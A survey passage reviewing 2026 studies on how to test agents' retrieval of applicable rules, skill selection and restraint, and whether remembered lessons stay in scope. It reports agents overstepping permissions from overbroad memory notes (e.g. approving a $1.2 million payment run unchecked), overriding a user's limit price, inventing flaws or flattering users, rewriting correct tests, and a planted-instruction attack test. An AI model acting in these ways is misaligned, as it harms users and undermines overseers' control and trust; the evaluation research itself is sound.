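Sun and colleagues did not score the matcher's choices against labels of which rules apply in any of these experiments. They infer good selection from better output, and the students rated only the rewrites. This inference is risky. In the basketball test, for instance, the executor is instructed to prefer "legal" if the rules it received do not establish a violation, so a search that missed every relevant rule could still earn full credit whenever the deal was legal.

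Ding and De la Cruz Weinstein (2026), in *When Retrieval Metrics Mislead*, measured retrieval and final decisions separately. They trained a small model to decide whether an airline's customer-service agent should go ahead with an action, check something first or refuse. In each of 85 test cases, they gave the model either the rule that governed the case or the top result of a similarity search. The search put the governing rule first in only 7% of cases.

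The model made decisions almost as well with the search results (macro-F1 of 0.58) as with the governing rules (0.60). Macro-F1 combines precision and recall, gives each of the three decisions equal weight and has a maximum of 1. The model scored 0.32 with a random wrong text and 0.21 with no text.

The search may have found other rules that worked just as well. An annotator reviewed the 79 results that were not the governing rule and classed 20 as sufficient or partly relevant and 59 as inapplicable. Ding and De la Cruz Weinstein suggest that the inapplicable texts helped because they resembled the circumstances of the case. This is more plausible because the collection included statements about particular bookings as well as rules. The search results were also about twice as long as the random texts, which may also have helped.

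With so few cases, the search results could be anywhere from much worse than the governing rules to somewhat better. Ding and De la Cruz Weinstein conclude that counting exact matches can make a search look less useful than it is, and they recommend also reporting the final decisions. In a test of fit, however, final decisions can make a search look better than it is, because a system can make reasonable decisions even when most of the guidance it is given does not apply.

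Sun and colleagues could have measured their matcher's precision and recall on the basketball problems. When Zhou and colleagues built *RuleArena*, annotators who knew the NBA's rules listed every rule relevant to each problem. Those lists refer to 54 long rules, whereas Sun and colleagues extracted 195 short ones, so they would first have had to work out which short rules belong to which long ones.

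Zhou and colleagues used the lists to study which rules a model applied when its prompt contained all of them. For the 2024 models, average precision across the basketball rules was 50% and average recall was 31%. Precision was lowest for rules with close substitutes. In one problem, a team was below the salary cap, but the model applied the signing exception for teams above the cap instead of the one for teams below it. Measuring accuracy alone would have shown that the answer was wrong, but not that the model had confused two similar rules.

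### Scoring the retrieved rules

In a study of automated driving, *Beyond Retrieval Relevance*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) scored retrieved rules directly. They wrote formal rules about road risks, and a program used the positions and movements of the vehicles and people the car had detected to work out which rules applied in each scene. The rules that applied were the answer key. Two searches, one based on keywords and the other on text similarity, then picked either 5 or 16 rules for each scene.

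| Search | Applicable rules found (recall) | Retrieved rules that applied (precision) |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords, 5 rules | 18.3% | 11.1% |
| Keywords, 16 rules | 65.6% | 8.1% |
| Text similarity, 5 rules | 29.3% | 12.6% |
| Text similarity, 16 rules | 33.9% | 4.0% |

Retrieving more rules brought in more of the applicable ones, but also many more that did not apply. Precision is low partly because the average includes scenes with no risk to report, where every retrieved rule counts as an error. Liu and colleagues list their own method at 100% on both measures. They explain that this score is guaranteed because the method applies the same formal rules that produced the answer key.

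The effect on driving was much smaller. Liu and colleagues gave the rules to a path-planning system and scored its plans for safety, progress, comfort and similarity to human driving. Retrieving 16 rules instead of 5 more than tripled the keyword search's recall but raised its planning score only from 62.0 to 62.9. The formal method scored 64.2. The plans alone would have given little indication of how much the searches differed.

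In one example of a retrieval error, a car ahead brakes suddenly for a pedestrian the camera cannot see. The applicable rule is that unexplained braking may mean something hidden is crossing the road. The keyword search instead matched the crosswalk and returned rules about visible pedestrians, including one about a person lying in front of the vehicle. The planner then braked gently, whereas it braked hard when given the right rule.

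Scoring of this kind needs an answer key for applicability, and relevance labels are a poor substitute. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026), a study of matching patients to clinical trials, compares the two for 357 patient-trial pairs. An older benchmark had recorded whether assessors would refer the patient to the trial, and the study added labels for whether the patient was eligible. Patients were eligible in 91% of the pairs marked "would refer" and 70% of those marked "may refer". They were also eligible in 32% of the pairs marked "would not refer", so a tester who treated that label as meaning ineligible would mislabel those patients.

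Recall should also be measured alongside precision. *CHI-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on healthcare administration, reports recall as the share of policies cited in the reference solution that an agent opened. The average over 6,750 runs was 29.3%, a clear sign that agents were not looking up the policies they needed. But an agent that opened the entire handbook would score 100%. Opening a policy also doesn't mean that the agent used it properly. In runs that failed because the agent's records contradicted the policy text, agents had opened 66.4% of the policies they needed.

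Yu and colleagues have models list the rules behind each answer and report recall and precision separately from the quality of the answer. Their precision counts a listed rule only if the model also applied it correctly. Low precision can therefore mean the model chose the wrong rules or misapplied the right ones.

### Recovering every applicable policy

A search can have high average recall and still often miss a rule that applies. Suppose four policies govern a case and the search finds each of them 90% of the time. Its average recall is 90%, but if the misses are independent, it finds all four only about 66% of the time. Nguy (2026), in *Which Rules Matter Now?*, argues that a test should check whether the search retrieved every applicable policy, because an organisation can break a rule it never looked at while complying with the others.

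In Nguy's example, an employee proposes sending two weeks of customer-support transcripts to a new outside company so that it can test automated summaries. The proposal involves purchasing, privacy, information security and the use of AI. It may also raise questions about sending data abroad and how long the company keeps its copies, although the employee mentions neither.

Nguy proposes *policy-centroid routing* to find these areas before anyone decides whether the action is allowed. The system starts with the embedding vectors of a policy's passages, scaled to length 1. Averaging them and scaling the result back to length 1 gives the policy's centroid, *c*. The system turns the proposed action into a vector *a* of length 1 in the same way and sends the policy for review if

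a · c ≥ τ,

where τ is a threshold fixed in advance. Any number of policies can pass. If none does, the case goes to whatever fallback the organisation has chosen, and the system must not treat the empty result as permission.

The mechanism still relies on similarity, so it has the weakness that Sun and colleagues set out to fix. Nguy acknowledges that averaging adds another, because common rules can outweigh a rare one. In a simplified case, the embeddings of nine passages from a returns policy point in the same direction, and the embedding of a tenth, on recalled products, is at right angles to them. The centroid has a similarity of 0.99 with the nine and 0.11 with the tenth. A request that matched the recall passage perfectly would also score 0.11 and probably miss the threshold.

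Nguy's system and Sun and colleagues' matcher also handle missing facts differently. The matcher returns "no" if the case lacks the facts needed to check a condition. Nguy's system is meant to pass on any policy that might govern the action and leave missing facts to the reviewer. If Samir does not say where his kettle came from, a search like Nguy's should still retrieve the clearance policy, so that the reviewer knows to ask.

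A system could find every applicable policy by returning all policies, so Nguy wants rival methods compared under the same review burden. The comparison would include ordinary similarity search, trained classifiers and existing software that checks structured requests against formal policies. Nguy would also report results for rare and overlapping policies separately, and would not give full credit for finding only one of several applicable policies. These requirements are sensible for any test of retrieval. Nguy sets out seven studies of the mechanism but has run none of them, and discloses an interest as an inventor on related patent applications.

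### Retrieving procedures from memory

Agents also search records of their own earlier work, where a useful record may involve quite different objects from the current task. *A Benchmark for Procedural Memory Retrieval in Language Agents* (Krishnan, 2025) tests whether a search finds the same procedure in another setting. For example, cleaning an apple and putting it in a cabinet takes the same steps as cleaning a salt shaker and putting it in a drawer. The benchmark scores the records that the search returns and does not have an agent carry out the task.

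Krishnan stored 78 records of simulated household tasks and searched them with 36 requests, half of which involved objects absent from the records. The language model GPT-5 rated the relevance of each result. The scores below are mean average precision, which is higher when relevant results come near the top of the list and has a maximum of 1.

| Search method | Familiar objects | Unfamiliar objects |
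|---|---|---|
| Keyword ranking (BM25) | 0.815 | 0.469 |
| Embeddings of the actions | 0.756 | 0.488 |
| Embeddings of summaries without object names | 0.754 | 0.671 |

The summaries ranked last of all six methods on familiar objects and first on unfamiliar ones, so a tester who used only familiar objects would have picked the wrong method. A language model had written the summaries in general terms such as "locate item, heat item, place item", so the search had fewer details to match on besides the procedure.

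It is unclear how much of the drop comes from the unfamiliar objects, because the memory also held fewer relevant records for those requests. Krishnan noticed this and built a second set of 40 requests, each with at least eight relevant records. But all 40 involve unfamiliar objects, so they can't be used to measure how large the drop would be if familiar and unfamiliar requests had the same number of relevant records.

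The grading is another weak point. Human annotators labelled 200 results, and their agreement with GPT-5 was only 0.178 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. GPT-5 rejected 89.5% of the results that people rejected. Together, the two figures imply that it accepted only about a quarter of the results that people accepted. Krishnan also calculates recall only within the results that a search returned, so relevant records that a method never found don't lower its recall.

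Even with better grading, the benchmark would measure whether two procedures are similar, not whether the stored one applies. For example, a record of heating a mug in a microwave would probably count as relevant to heating a metal bowl because the steps are identical, even though metal can spark in a microwave.

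## Testing whether an agent leaves inapplicable skills unused

Many agents now have a library of *skills*, which are written procedures stored in files. Krishnan's benchmark checks whether a search finds a similar procedure, but the agent still has to decide whether to use it. Several studies from 2026 test that decision.

### From a short description to a decision

At first, an agent usually sees only each skill's name and a short description, which are listed by the harness (the program that runs the model and its tools). The model asks for the full file if it thinks the skill applies. Suppose the refund desk has a skill called "full-refund", described as "Use when a customer returns an item". The full file requires the item to be unopened. Owen's opened kettle matches the description but fails this condition. The agent can leave the file closed, open it and drop the procedure after reading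 the condition, or open it and give him a full refund anyway.

Paying Owen is clearly wrong, but whether a test should penalise the agent for opening the file is less clear. Reading a file unnecessarily takes time and adds irrelevant text to the prompt. However, if the condition appears only in the file, the agent has to open the file to check it.

Han, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SKILL-USE*, score the stages separately, using 79 real skills and 177 tasks that call for them. Their *trigger* score records whether the agent opened the right skill. *Compliance* is the weighted share of the prescribed steps it carried out, and *boundary* is the weighted share of the skill's prohibitions it respected. The overall score for a run is

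trigger × (0.7 × compliance + 0.3 × boundary),

so an agent that never opens the skill gets zero. The best of 16 combinations of model and harness, GPT-5.5 in Claude Code, averaged 0.613.

Models that rarely open the right skill can still follow it about as well as models that open it often. In Claude Code, GPT-5.5 opened the right skill in 97% of runs and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in only 32%, but their compliance after opening it was similar, at 0.63 and 0.59. How often a model opens the right skill also depends on the harness. In Codex, OpenAI's harness, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's rate rose to 65%. When Han and colleagues put the entire skill in the prompt from the start, models used the right skill more often but followed it about as well as before.

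An agent that has opened a suitable skill may still have to adapt parts of it or abandon it. In *Demystifying Agent Skills*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared runs of the same tasks with no earlier experience, with cleaned-up records of earlier runs, and with a skill distilled from those records. A model judge labelled the main behaviour in each run. In 10.0% of the 528 runs with a skill, it judged that the agent had misapplied or ignored the guidance. Often the skill's advice was plausible, but the agent followed it mechanically, missed a condition or carried over an assumption that no longer held. The judge gave the same label to 0.8% of the runs with no earlier experience, where the agent had no such guidance, so some of the labels are wrong.

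### A test of restraint

All 177 tasks in Han and colleagues' main test call for a skill, so an agent that opened every skill would get a perfect trigger score. Han and colleagues therefore wrote 53 more tasks that overlap with a skill in topic but do not require its procedure to produce the requested output. The prompts do not warn the agent against using the skill. Six models attempted the tasks in Claude Code, and each model's avoidance score is the share of tasks on which it did not call the skill.

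All six models made the same choice on 44 of the tasks. They did not call the skill when there was an obvious cue, such as the name of a different software framework. They all called it on some tasks that asked for a document on the skill's topic.

The differences between models come from the other nine tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each called the skill in seven of them, GLM-5.1 in two, and the other three models in none. (For one task, the published list includes two models but gives a count of one, so one of these figures may be too high by one.) Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 therefore left the skill unused in at most 46 of the 53 tasks, or 87%.

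These two models were also the best at using skills that did apply, and the rank correlation between avoidance and the main score was negative. Han and colleagues conclude that following a skill and recognising when not to use it depend on separate judgments. Six models are too few to establish this. Even if avoidance and skill use were unrelated, the two models with the most unnecessary calls would also be the two best skill users one time in 15.

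The correlation could also arise because some models open skills more readily whatever the task. This raises their main score, which is zero when the skill is not opened, and lowers their avoidance score. GPT-5.5 opened the right skill about three times as often as GLM-5.1 but made only four to six more unnecessary calls in 53 tasks, a difference of roughly 10 percentage points. Its recall minus its false-application rate was more than 50 points higher, so it was much better at distinguishing tasks that needed the skill from tasks that did not, despite its lower avoidance score.

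That comparison is rough because the two sets of tasks are not pairs that differ in one fact. A fairer test would match each of the 53 tasks with a similar one that does need the skill. It would also help to record what the agent does after opening the file, since the avoidance score counts a call as a failure even if the agent reads the procedure and does not use it.

### Choosing the wrong skills for the test

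An agent can easily leave skills unused when they have nothing to do with its task. In *Skill or Skip?*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a model to skip unhelpful skills, then added 10, 20 or 50 irrelevant ones to its library of 18. The added skills covered subjects such as music streaming and fitness tracking, which did not overlap with any test task. They accounted for 0 of the model's 301 skill calls when 10 were added, 5 of 250 when 20 were added, and 0 of 263 when 50 were added. The model had been trained to skip skills, but even an agent without that training has little reason to open a fitness-tracking procedure to process a refund.

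Zhu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *SkillCoach*, varied how closely the irrelevant skills resembled the right ones. In this experiment, models could list, search and read skill files, and then had to name the applicable skills or abstain. When at least one skill applies, the selection score is

2 × (applicable skills chosen) / (skills chosen + applicable skills).

A model that chooses the one applicable skill and one irrelevant skill scores 2/3. When no skill applies, a model scores 1 for choosing nothing and 0 for choosing any skill.

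The table shows the selection scores when the library contained the right skills and 50 irrelevant ones.

| Model | Irrelevant skills unrelated to the task | Irrelevant skills very similar to the right ones |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.84 | 0.59 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.70 | 0.46 |

Skills that only came from the same domain had an intermediate effect. Similar skills make it harder to pick the right one, but the table does not show whether models abstain when no skill fits. Zhu and colleagues tested that separately, and most models abstained at high rates even when the library contained related skills.

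A shared topic alone therefore does not make a test of restraint difficult. Only near misses test restraint properly, such as Owen's request when the full-refund skill is available. The document tasks that misled all six of Han and colleagues' models suggest another near miss, in which a manager asks the agent to write a notice about refunds. The request matches the skill's topic, but there is no refund to process.

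The tester also has to check that each near miss fails a condition, because a label that names the best skill for a task does not show that every other skill is inapplicable. Jiang and colleagues gave agents pools of 5 to 100 skills, in which only certain skills counted as right for the task. When the alternatives were similar to the right skills, 53% of the skills agents picked from pools of 5 were right, compared with 44% from pools of 100. With random alternatives, the figures were 78% and 70%. But when agents carried out the tasks with the whole pool available, their success rate stayed around 40% with similar alternatives and ranged from 32% to 42% with random ones. Jiang and colleagues suggest that related skills can provide useful partial help.

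### The right skill at the wrong moment

Whether a skill applies can also change during a task. Chen and colleagues describe two failures in ALFWorld, a simulated household. In one, the agent had to put a tomato on a microwave. It unnecessarily called a skill for heating objects and took 18 steps to finish a task that takes about 6. In the other, the agent had to examine an alarm clock under a desk lamp. It chose the right skill but called it before picking up the lamp, then repeated the failed call until it ran out of steps.

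An agent can also override a user's instruction after calling a suitable skill. In a simulated stock-trading task, the user wanted to buy 100 shares at a limit price of $150. Without the skill, the agent placed the order correctly. After calling a skill for placing stock orders, it looked up the current price of $227.16, used that instead, and found that the account had too little money. The skill's text includes an instruction to preserve the user's limit price, so its wording did not cause the mistake.

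Chen and colleagues compared 513 pairs of runs on the same tasks, one with access to skills and one without. Access improved the outcome in 13.5% of pairs, worsened it in 8.4% and made no clear difference in the rest. The skills that agents called in the worsened runs were about as similar to the task as those in the improved runs, with average embedding similarities of 0.719 and 0.721. A similarity threshold would therefore be a poor way to prevent harmful calls.

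To label individual decisions for training, Chen and colleagues stopped a run at a chosen point and continued it twice from the same history, once with the skill and once without. They preferred the continuation that completed the task, or the shorter one if both did. If both failed, they discarded the comparison. They trained the model on these labels and on comparisons of whole runs that succeeded with ones that failed.

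On ALFWorld, Qwen3-8B completed 78.9% of tasks without skills and 75.8% with them. After three rounds of training, it completed 86.7% and made 0.44 skill calls per task instead of 2.55. Without this training, an instruction to avoid unnecessary calls reduced them to 1.41 per task, but success fell to 71.9%.

Testers could use the same forks to measure the effect of a single call. But the labels show whether a skill helped, which can differ from whether it applied. Suppose the shop requires agents to check every kettle's serial number before paying a refund. For Ruth, the check adds a step without changing the result, so the fork would favour skipping it. The procedure still applies to her, and an agent that learned to skip it would miss a fraudulent return.

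### Storing the limits of a procedure

Agents can also write skills themselves from tasks they have completed. Such a skill may record how the agent succeeded without recording when the method stops being suitable. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Not to Imitate*, tested whether adding this information helps. They compared an agent without stored skills to agents with three types of skill:

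- a bare procedure, with its goal, steps and tools
- the same procedure with conditions for when it applies
- a fuller version that also has warning signs, actions to avoid and notes on recovering from errors

The fuller version came with software that checked proposed actions against these limits and gave repair hints after a failure, so it differed in more than its text.

The table shows the percentage of tasks completed correctly in two tests. One has 800 conversations in which the model must call the right software functions, and the other has 168 tasks in a simulated set of apps. The sizes are the models' parameter counts.

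| Test and Qwen model | No skills | Bare procedure | With conditions | Fuller version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calls, 8B | 34.1 | 33.9 | 35.3 | 38.9 |
| Function calls, 14B | 39.9 | 37.4 | 41.0 | 42.5 |
| Function calls, 32B | 43.5 | 46.8 | 46.4 | 46.9 |
| Function calls, 397B | 52.0 | 53.4 | 51.6 | 53.8 |
| App tasks, 8B | 29.8 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 36.3 |
| App tasks, 14B | 33.3 | 46.4 | 53.6 | 57.1 |
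| App tasks, 32B | 62.5 | 66.1 | 60.1 | 76.2 |
| App tasks, 397B | 35.1 | 53.0 | 53.0 | 54.8 |

Agents did worse with stored skills than with none in four cells of the table. The clearest case is the 14B model given the bare procedure, which got 20 fewer function-calling conversations right than it did without skills. The other three drops were two to four tasks each.

Adding conditions to the procedure did not reliably help. It improved three of the eight results, left two unchanged and worsened three. The fuller version had the highest score in every row, but its lead varied a lot. In function calling with the 32B model, it beat the bare procedure by one conversation in 800. In the app tasks with the same model, it completed 17 more tasks out of 168. Lin and colleagues' headline gain of 23.8 points, for the 14B model on app tasks, is over having no skills, and the gain over the bare procedure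 was 10.7 points.

Some of the function-calling conversations lack information the model needs for the call, so they resemble near misses. The 397B model got 44.5% of these right without skills, 40.0% with bare procedures and 38.5% with conditions. With the fuller version it got 44.0% right, which avoided most of the harm but was no better than using no skills.

Lin and colleagues also ran a test in which an attacker plants instructions in the material an agent reads. The 8B model completed 41.0% of users' tasks without skills, 31.5% with bare procedures and 35.9% with the fuller version. Bare procedures raised the attacker's success rate from 8.0% to 10.0%, while the fuller version lowered it to 5.9%.

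To find out which part of the fuller version mattered, they tested the 8B model with the added text but without the repair software. It scored 38.4% on function calls, almost as high as with both. On app tasks, it scored 29.2% with only the text, slightly below its score without skills, and 25.6% with only the repair software. The improvement on app tasks evidently required both.

Lin and colleagues also looked at the model's preferences just before it chose a tool. They selected cases where a similar stored skill did not apply and calculated

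margin = highest score of a wrong tool − highest score of the right tool or of abstaining.

The scores are logits, the numbers a model converts into probabilities for its next token. A positive margin means the model prefers a wrong tool. For the 8B model, the average margin was 7.31 without skills, 10.71 with two bare procedures and 2.26 with two fuller ones. Replacing the limits with the same amount of irrelevant text gave a margin of 6.60, and replacing them with procedural text gave 5.14, so the longer prompt does not account for the whole drop.

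At a margin of 2.26, the model still favours the wrong tool by odds of nearly ten to one. The limits greatly weakened this preference but did not usually reverse it. These results come from Qwen models with extended reasoning switched off, and models that reason before acting may use written conditions better.

### Comparing runs with and without skills

Comparing an agent's scores with a no-guidance baseline can reveal harm from a skill even when nobody has labelled where the skill applies. The best-known example is *SkillsBench*, which gave agents skills that people had chosen for each task. *SkillBuffBench* (Dong, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that these skills raised the average *SkillsBench* score by 16.6 percentage points across 87 tasks and 18 combinations of model and harness. Scores still fell on 13 of the tasks. Some small drops would occur by chance, but a skill that looks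 right to a person can evidently make an agent do worse.

This comparison does not test whether the agent can choose skills, because someone has already chosen them. Dong and colleagues' own benchmark adds a condition in which the agent chooses from a whole library. Comparing the two conditions would show how much of the skills' benefit is lost when the agent has to find and select them itself. The researchers have not yet published results. They plan to test 11 models on four research tasks, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, which are newer than the models in the other skill tests. To also measure whether the agent leaves inapplicable skills unused, they would need a library in which some skills seem relevant but none apply.

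Baselines can also show whether an agent benefits from following a skill only partly. Han and colleagues took 779 runs in which the agent had opened the right skill and compared each with a run by the same model on the same task without the skill library. Agents that scored below about 0.5 for skill use completed less of the task than they did without skills, while those that scored higher completed more. This comparison does not prove Han and colleagues' conclusion that half-followed procedures do harm, because an agent that gets stuck for some other reason will also leave both the procedure and the task unfinished.

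When an agent has many skills at once, a simple baseline cannot show which of them helped. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Skills Help*, estimate each skill's contribution by *random masking*. They run the same task repeatedly, each time with a random selection of skills in the prompt, and calculate

effect = success rate with the skill − success rate without it.

Suppose a tester runs Owen's case 12 times in this way. One of the five runs with the full-refund skill ends correctly, compared with five of the seven runs without it. The skill's estimated effect on Owen's case is 1/5 − 5/7, or about −0.51. The same skill might have a positive effect in Ruth's case, and averaging the two effects could make the skill look harmless.

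In a simulated set of apps, Wang and colleagues found skills that appeared to help on some tasks and hurt on others. One skill has the agent check that names in a note match the user's contacts before requesting money. Its estimated effect was +0.50 on tasks about shared expenses and −0.67 on tasks that involved a single app, where the check was unnecessary. Its average effect was only −0.03.

However, each estimate is very uncertain. Wang and colleagues used 12 random selections and 15 tasks, which gives each estimate a standard deviation of up to 0.29. They report that over 90% of the 103 skills had effects that varied by more than 0.40 between tasks, and take this as a sign that nearly every skill helps on some tasks and hurts on others. But with that much noise, the highest and lowest of 15 estimates would typically be about 1.0 apart even for a skill with no effect, and about 0.5 apart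 with half as much noise. Reducing the standard deviation to 0.10 would take about 104 random selections, or 1,560 runs instead of 180.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they have too little data to test the individual estimates, so they tested whether the estimates were useful for removing skills that seemed likely to hurt on each new task. With GPT-5.1, this raised the success rate by 7.5 percentage points on the easier of two sets of app tasks. Removing the skills with the highest estimates instead lowered performance by 4.7 points, which suggests that the estimates are somewhat informative.

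On the harder set, GPT-5.1 completed 52.5% of tasks without skills, 49.9% with the full skill library and 66.4% with Wang and colleagues' complete method. That method also rewrites some skills and adds five handwritten templates, so removing harmful skills accounts for only part of the gain. In a separate customer-service test, the method did not improve GPT-5.1's performance.

In one case from Wang and colleagues, GPT-5.1 failed to buy a suitable coffee grinder until their method removed two skills, one of them about music playback. This is consistent with Chen and colleagues' finding that their model almost never called unrelated skills, because Wang and colleagues put the skills' full text in the prompt, so the agent could not choose which ones to open.

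The method still relies on similarity to decide which skills to remove. For a new task, it averages the estimated effects from the eight most similar of the 15 earlier tasks, giving the closest ones more weight. If Ruth's case were among the earlier tasks and Owen's were new, hers would probably be one of the closest matches. The method could then keep the full-refund skill for Owen because it had worked for Ruth.

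## Testing whether remembered lessons stay within their scope

Agents also keep notes on what they have learned about their users and their work, and many systems load these notes at the start of later sessions. People usually write a skill for reuse, but a note may come from a remark about one afternoon's work. Suppose the manager of the refund desk is clearing a backlog of returned mugs, gets tired of approving each refund, and tells the agent to stop asking and just refund them. The agent writes down that the manager does not want to approve refunds. The next week a café returns £6,000 worth of kettles with a receipt that looks wrong, and the agent pays the refund without asking anyone.

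The manager did give the permission, and nobody has tampered with the agent's memory, so a check for false or malicious notes would find nothing wrong.

### Three scopes

Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Trap*, describe this failure formally. They write *H* for the history of the first session, *m* for the memory that the agent carries away from it, and π for the agent, and they compare three sets of situations:

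- sc(*H*): the situations in which the lesson of the first session is warranted
- sc(*m*): the situations that the memory covers as worded
- sc_π(*m*): the situations in which the agent acts on the memory

At the refund desk, sc(*H*) is the backlog of mugs and sc(*m*) is every refund. The café's kettles turn out to be in sc_π(*m*).

The agent makes a mistake when it acts on a memory in a situation outside sc(*H*). If the situation is inside sc(*m*), the agent wrote the memory too broadly. If the situation is also outside sc(*m*), the agent read the memory as covering a situation it did not cover.

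A small example separates the two mistakes. Suppose that acting without asking is right in one context, *c*₀, and harmful everywhere else. The agent could write either of two notes:

m_full = (act, *c*₀)  and  m_gist = (act, ·),

where the dot means that the note gives no context. An agent that follows its notes to the letter does no harm with m_full. With m_gist it does harm in every situation other than *c*₀, so if backlog mugs make up 5% of refunds, it wrongly skips approval for the other 95%. The remembered action is the same in both notes and is still correct for the mugs. An agent that has m_full and pays the café anyway has made the mistake in reading.

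In practice, sc(*H*) is hard to determine because it depends on what the manager meant. A second backlog of mugs is probably covered, and a backlog of teapots might be. Liang and colleagues avoid these borderline cases by testing agents on tasks that are clearly outside the original scope.

### A harmless session, then a new one

In the first session of each experiment, the agent does a scripted, harmless job in which a preference or procedure makes sense. It then starts a different task in a new session with either no memory, the full transcript of the first session, or a note it wrote itself. The software loads the memory automatically, so a failed search cannot affect the result. Because the right way to do the second task is the same in all three conditions, any extra harm in the two with memory comes from overgeneralising.

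The transcript arm helps locate the mistake. A transcript records exactly what happened, so Liang and colleagues treat its scope as equal to sc(*H*) and count any harm it causes as a mistake in reading.

In the permission experiment, the first session was a small coding chore, such as deleting an old to-do file. When the agent asked for confirmation, the user told it not to bother asking. The second session had much higher stakes, which a model judge rated at a median of 9 out of 10, compared with 2 for the chores. In 200 scenarios, the agent could discover a reason to check with the user before acting, and in another 100, it could run an optional check that would reveal a problem. The instructions for the second session told the agent to be careful with irreversible actions.

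Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 acted unsafely in less than 1% of episodes without memory. With their own notes, they did so in 66–81% and 35–58% of episodes respectively, depending on the set of scenarios. In one example, a user had let Sonnet 4.6 delete some benchmark results without checking, and the model wrote in its notes that the user "does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions". It later had to apply the settings for a $1.2 million payment run to an unfamiliar account. It questioned the account in all ten attempts without the note, but applied the settings in all ten with it.

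The first sessions were all about code, but the notes did as much harm in everyday matters such as housing and immigration. The table gives the share of episodes in which the agent took an unsafe action in the 100 everyday scenarios where it should have checked with the user.

| Claude model | No memory | Transcript | Own note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.4% | 33.7% | 79.0% |
| Opus 4.7 | 0.6% | 22.6% | 57.6% |
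| Sonnet 5 | 10.9% | 13.7% | 39.1% |
| Opus 4.8 | 1.3% | 17.0% | 16.1% |
| Fable 5 | 1.3% | 2.9% | 4.8% |

Agents evidently make both kinds of mistake. Transcripts alone raised the rate for every model, and notes raised it much further for most models. The gap between the two columns only roughly measures the errors introduced when the notes are written, because a one-line instruction is also easier to notice than the same words in a long transcript. The gap also depends on the task. Sonnet 4.6's rate was about 83% with either form of memory when it had to apply a batch of decisions that were marked as reviewed but included a harmful one.

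The problem can arise even when the user does not waive confirmation. In one variant, the user said "you should prioritize speed here" but did not mention asking for confirmation. Only 32 of the 575 resulting notes tied the remark to that task, and Sonnet 4.6's rate of unsafe actions rose to between 51% and 72%.

Five of the six models in the study are Claude models. The sixth, OpenAI's GPT-5.6, wrote narrower notes. Only 15% of its notes stated a standing rule, compared with 69–94% for the Claude models. GPT-5.6's notes still increased unsafe actions in every set of scenarios. The researchers designed the scenarios to expose the failure, so the rates do not measure how often it happens in ordinary use.

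### Kindness and strictness

Liang and colleagues also tested whether a request about tone would affect an agent's judgment. In some first sessions, the user described a painful event and asked for kindness. In others, the user was angry that lenient feedback had let errors through. The agent then assessed work the user presented as their own.

Notes about kindness made agents too lenient. When the user had supposedly written the weaker of two poems, Sonnet 4.6 preferred that poem in 55% of pairs, up from 21% without memory. The model also missed errors in 29% of incorrect mathematical solutions, up from 22%. Notes about strictness had the opposite effect and were often more harmful. Opus 4.7 claimed to find flaws in about 60% of 40 sound arguments, compared with about 1% without memory.

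This is less clearly a case of the agent applying a lesson outside its scope. A student who complains about lenient marking probably wants strict comments on the next essay, so the note applies. The agent's mistake is inventing a flaw, which the student didn't ask for on any reasonable reading of the request. These results therefore mix errors about when a preference applies with errors about what it requires.

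In a third experiment, agents that had correctly repaired outdated software tests went on to rewrite correct tests that had caught real faults.

Other researchers have studied how personal details leak into unrelated tasks. A refund agent might remember that Ruth is a vegetarian and mention it while refunding her kettle. Liang and colleagues list two 2026 benchmarks, OP-Bench and PersistBench, among studies that found such leakage or an increase in flattery. They say these studies mostly give the agent a ready-made memory. This design can catch mistakes in how the agent reads a memory but not in how it writes one, since the agent did not write it.

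### Judging notes by their wording

One possible safeguard is to read the notes before the agent uses them. Liang and colleagues had a model judge rate both the permission notes and the users' instructions on a scale from 0 (permission to do one thing once) to 4 (general permission that includes irreversible actions affecting other people). Of 599 notes, 93% were broader than the instruction they were based on, by two levels on average.

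But the ratings did not consistently predict what agents did. Notes rated 2 or lower led to unsafe actions in 79% of episodes, close to the 86% for notes rated 4. Liang and colleagues conclude that testers have to check behaviour as well as text. However, the comparison provides little evidence about notes that keep the original scope. The median rating for the instructions was 1, so a note rated 2 was usually still too broad. The transcripts are better evidence that agents can overgeneralise from an accurate record.

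Whether a note is worded as a standing rule does seem to matter. When the memory file already contained a long profile of the user's hobbies, Sonnet 4.6 wrote fewer notes that stated a standing rule, and its average rate of unsafe actions fell from 80% to 53%. The notes that did state a standing rule were as harmful as before, so the others must have been less harmful. Checking notes for standing rules might therefore be more useful than rating their breadth.

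Notes can also lose their conditions later, when an agent revises them. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, gave GPT-5.4 19 visual puzzles that it could solve without any memory. The model then wrote general lessons from the correct solutions and revised them after each puzzle. By the tenth round it solved only 52.6% of the same puzzles. When it wrote the lessons from all the solutions at once, it still solved every puzzle, so the repeated rewriting caused the decline. The researchers identify lost conditions as one of three causes, along with lessons that lump together unlike problems and lessons that fit a few examples too closely. In several other tests, agents did about as well with the raw records of earlier tasks as with lessons distilled from them.

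### Lessons that an agent fails to apply

Every second session in *The Memory Trap* lies outside the scope of the memory, so the experiments can measure false applications but not missed ones. An agent that ignored its notes would get the best possible score. Fable 5's low rates could therefore come from recognising where a permission ends or from giving its notes little weight. A third session with another backlog of mugs, where the agent should pay without asking, would help to distinguish the two. A request for approval there would count as a missed application.

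*TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests for missed applications in long conversations. Early on, the user mentions something that will matter later, such as having put a cello in the boot of a taxi. The conversation moves to other subjects until an event makes the earlier remark important. When the user says they have arrived, the model should remind them about the cello without being asked. Other cases involve deadlines, personal rules, interrupted tasks, and security checks that a programmer has temporarily switched off.

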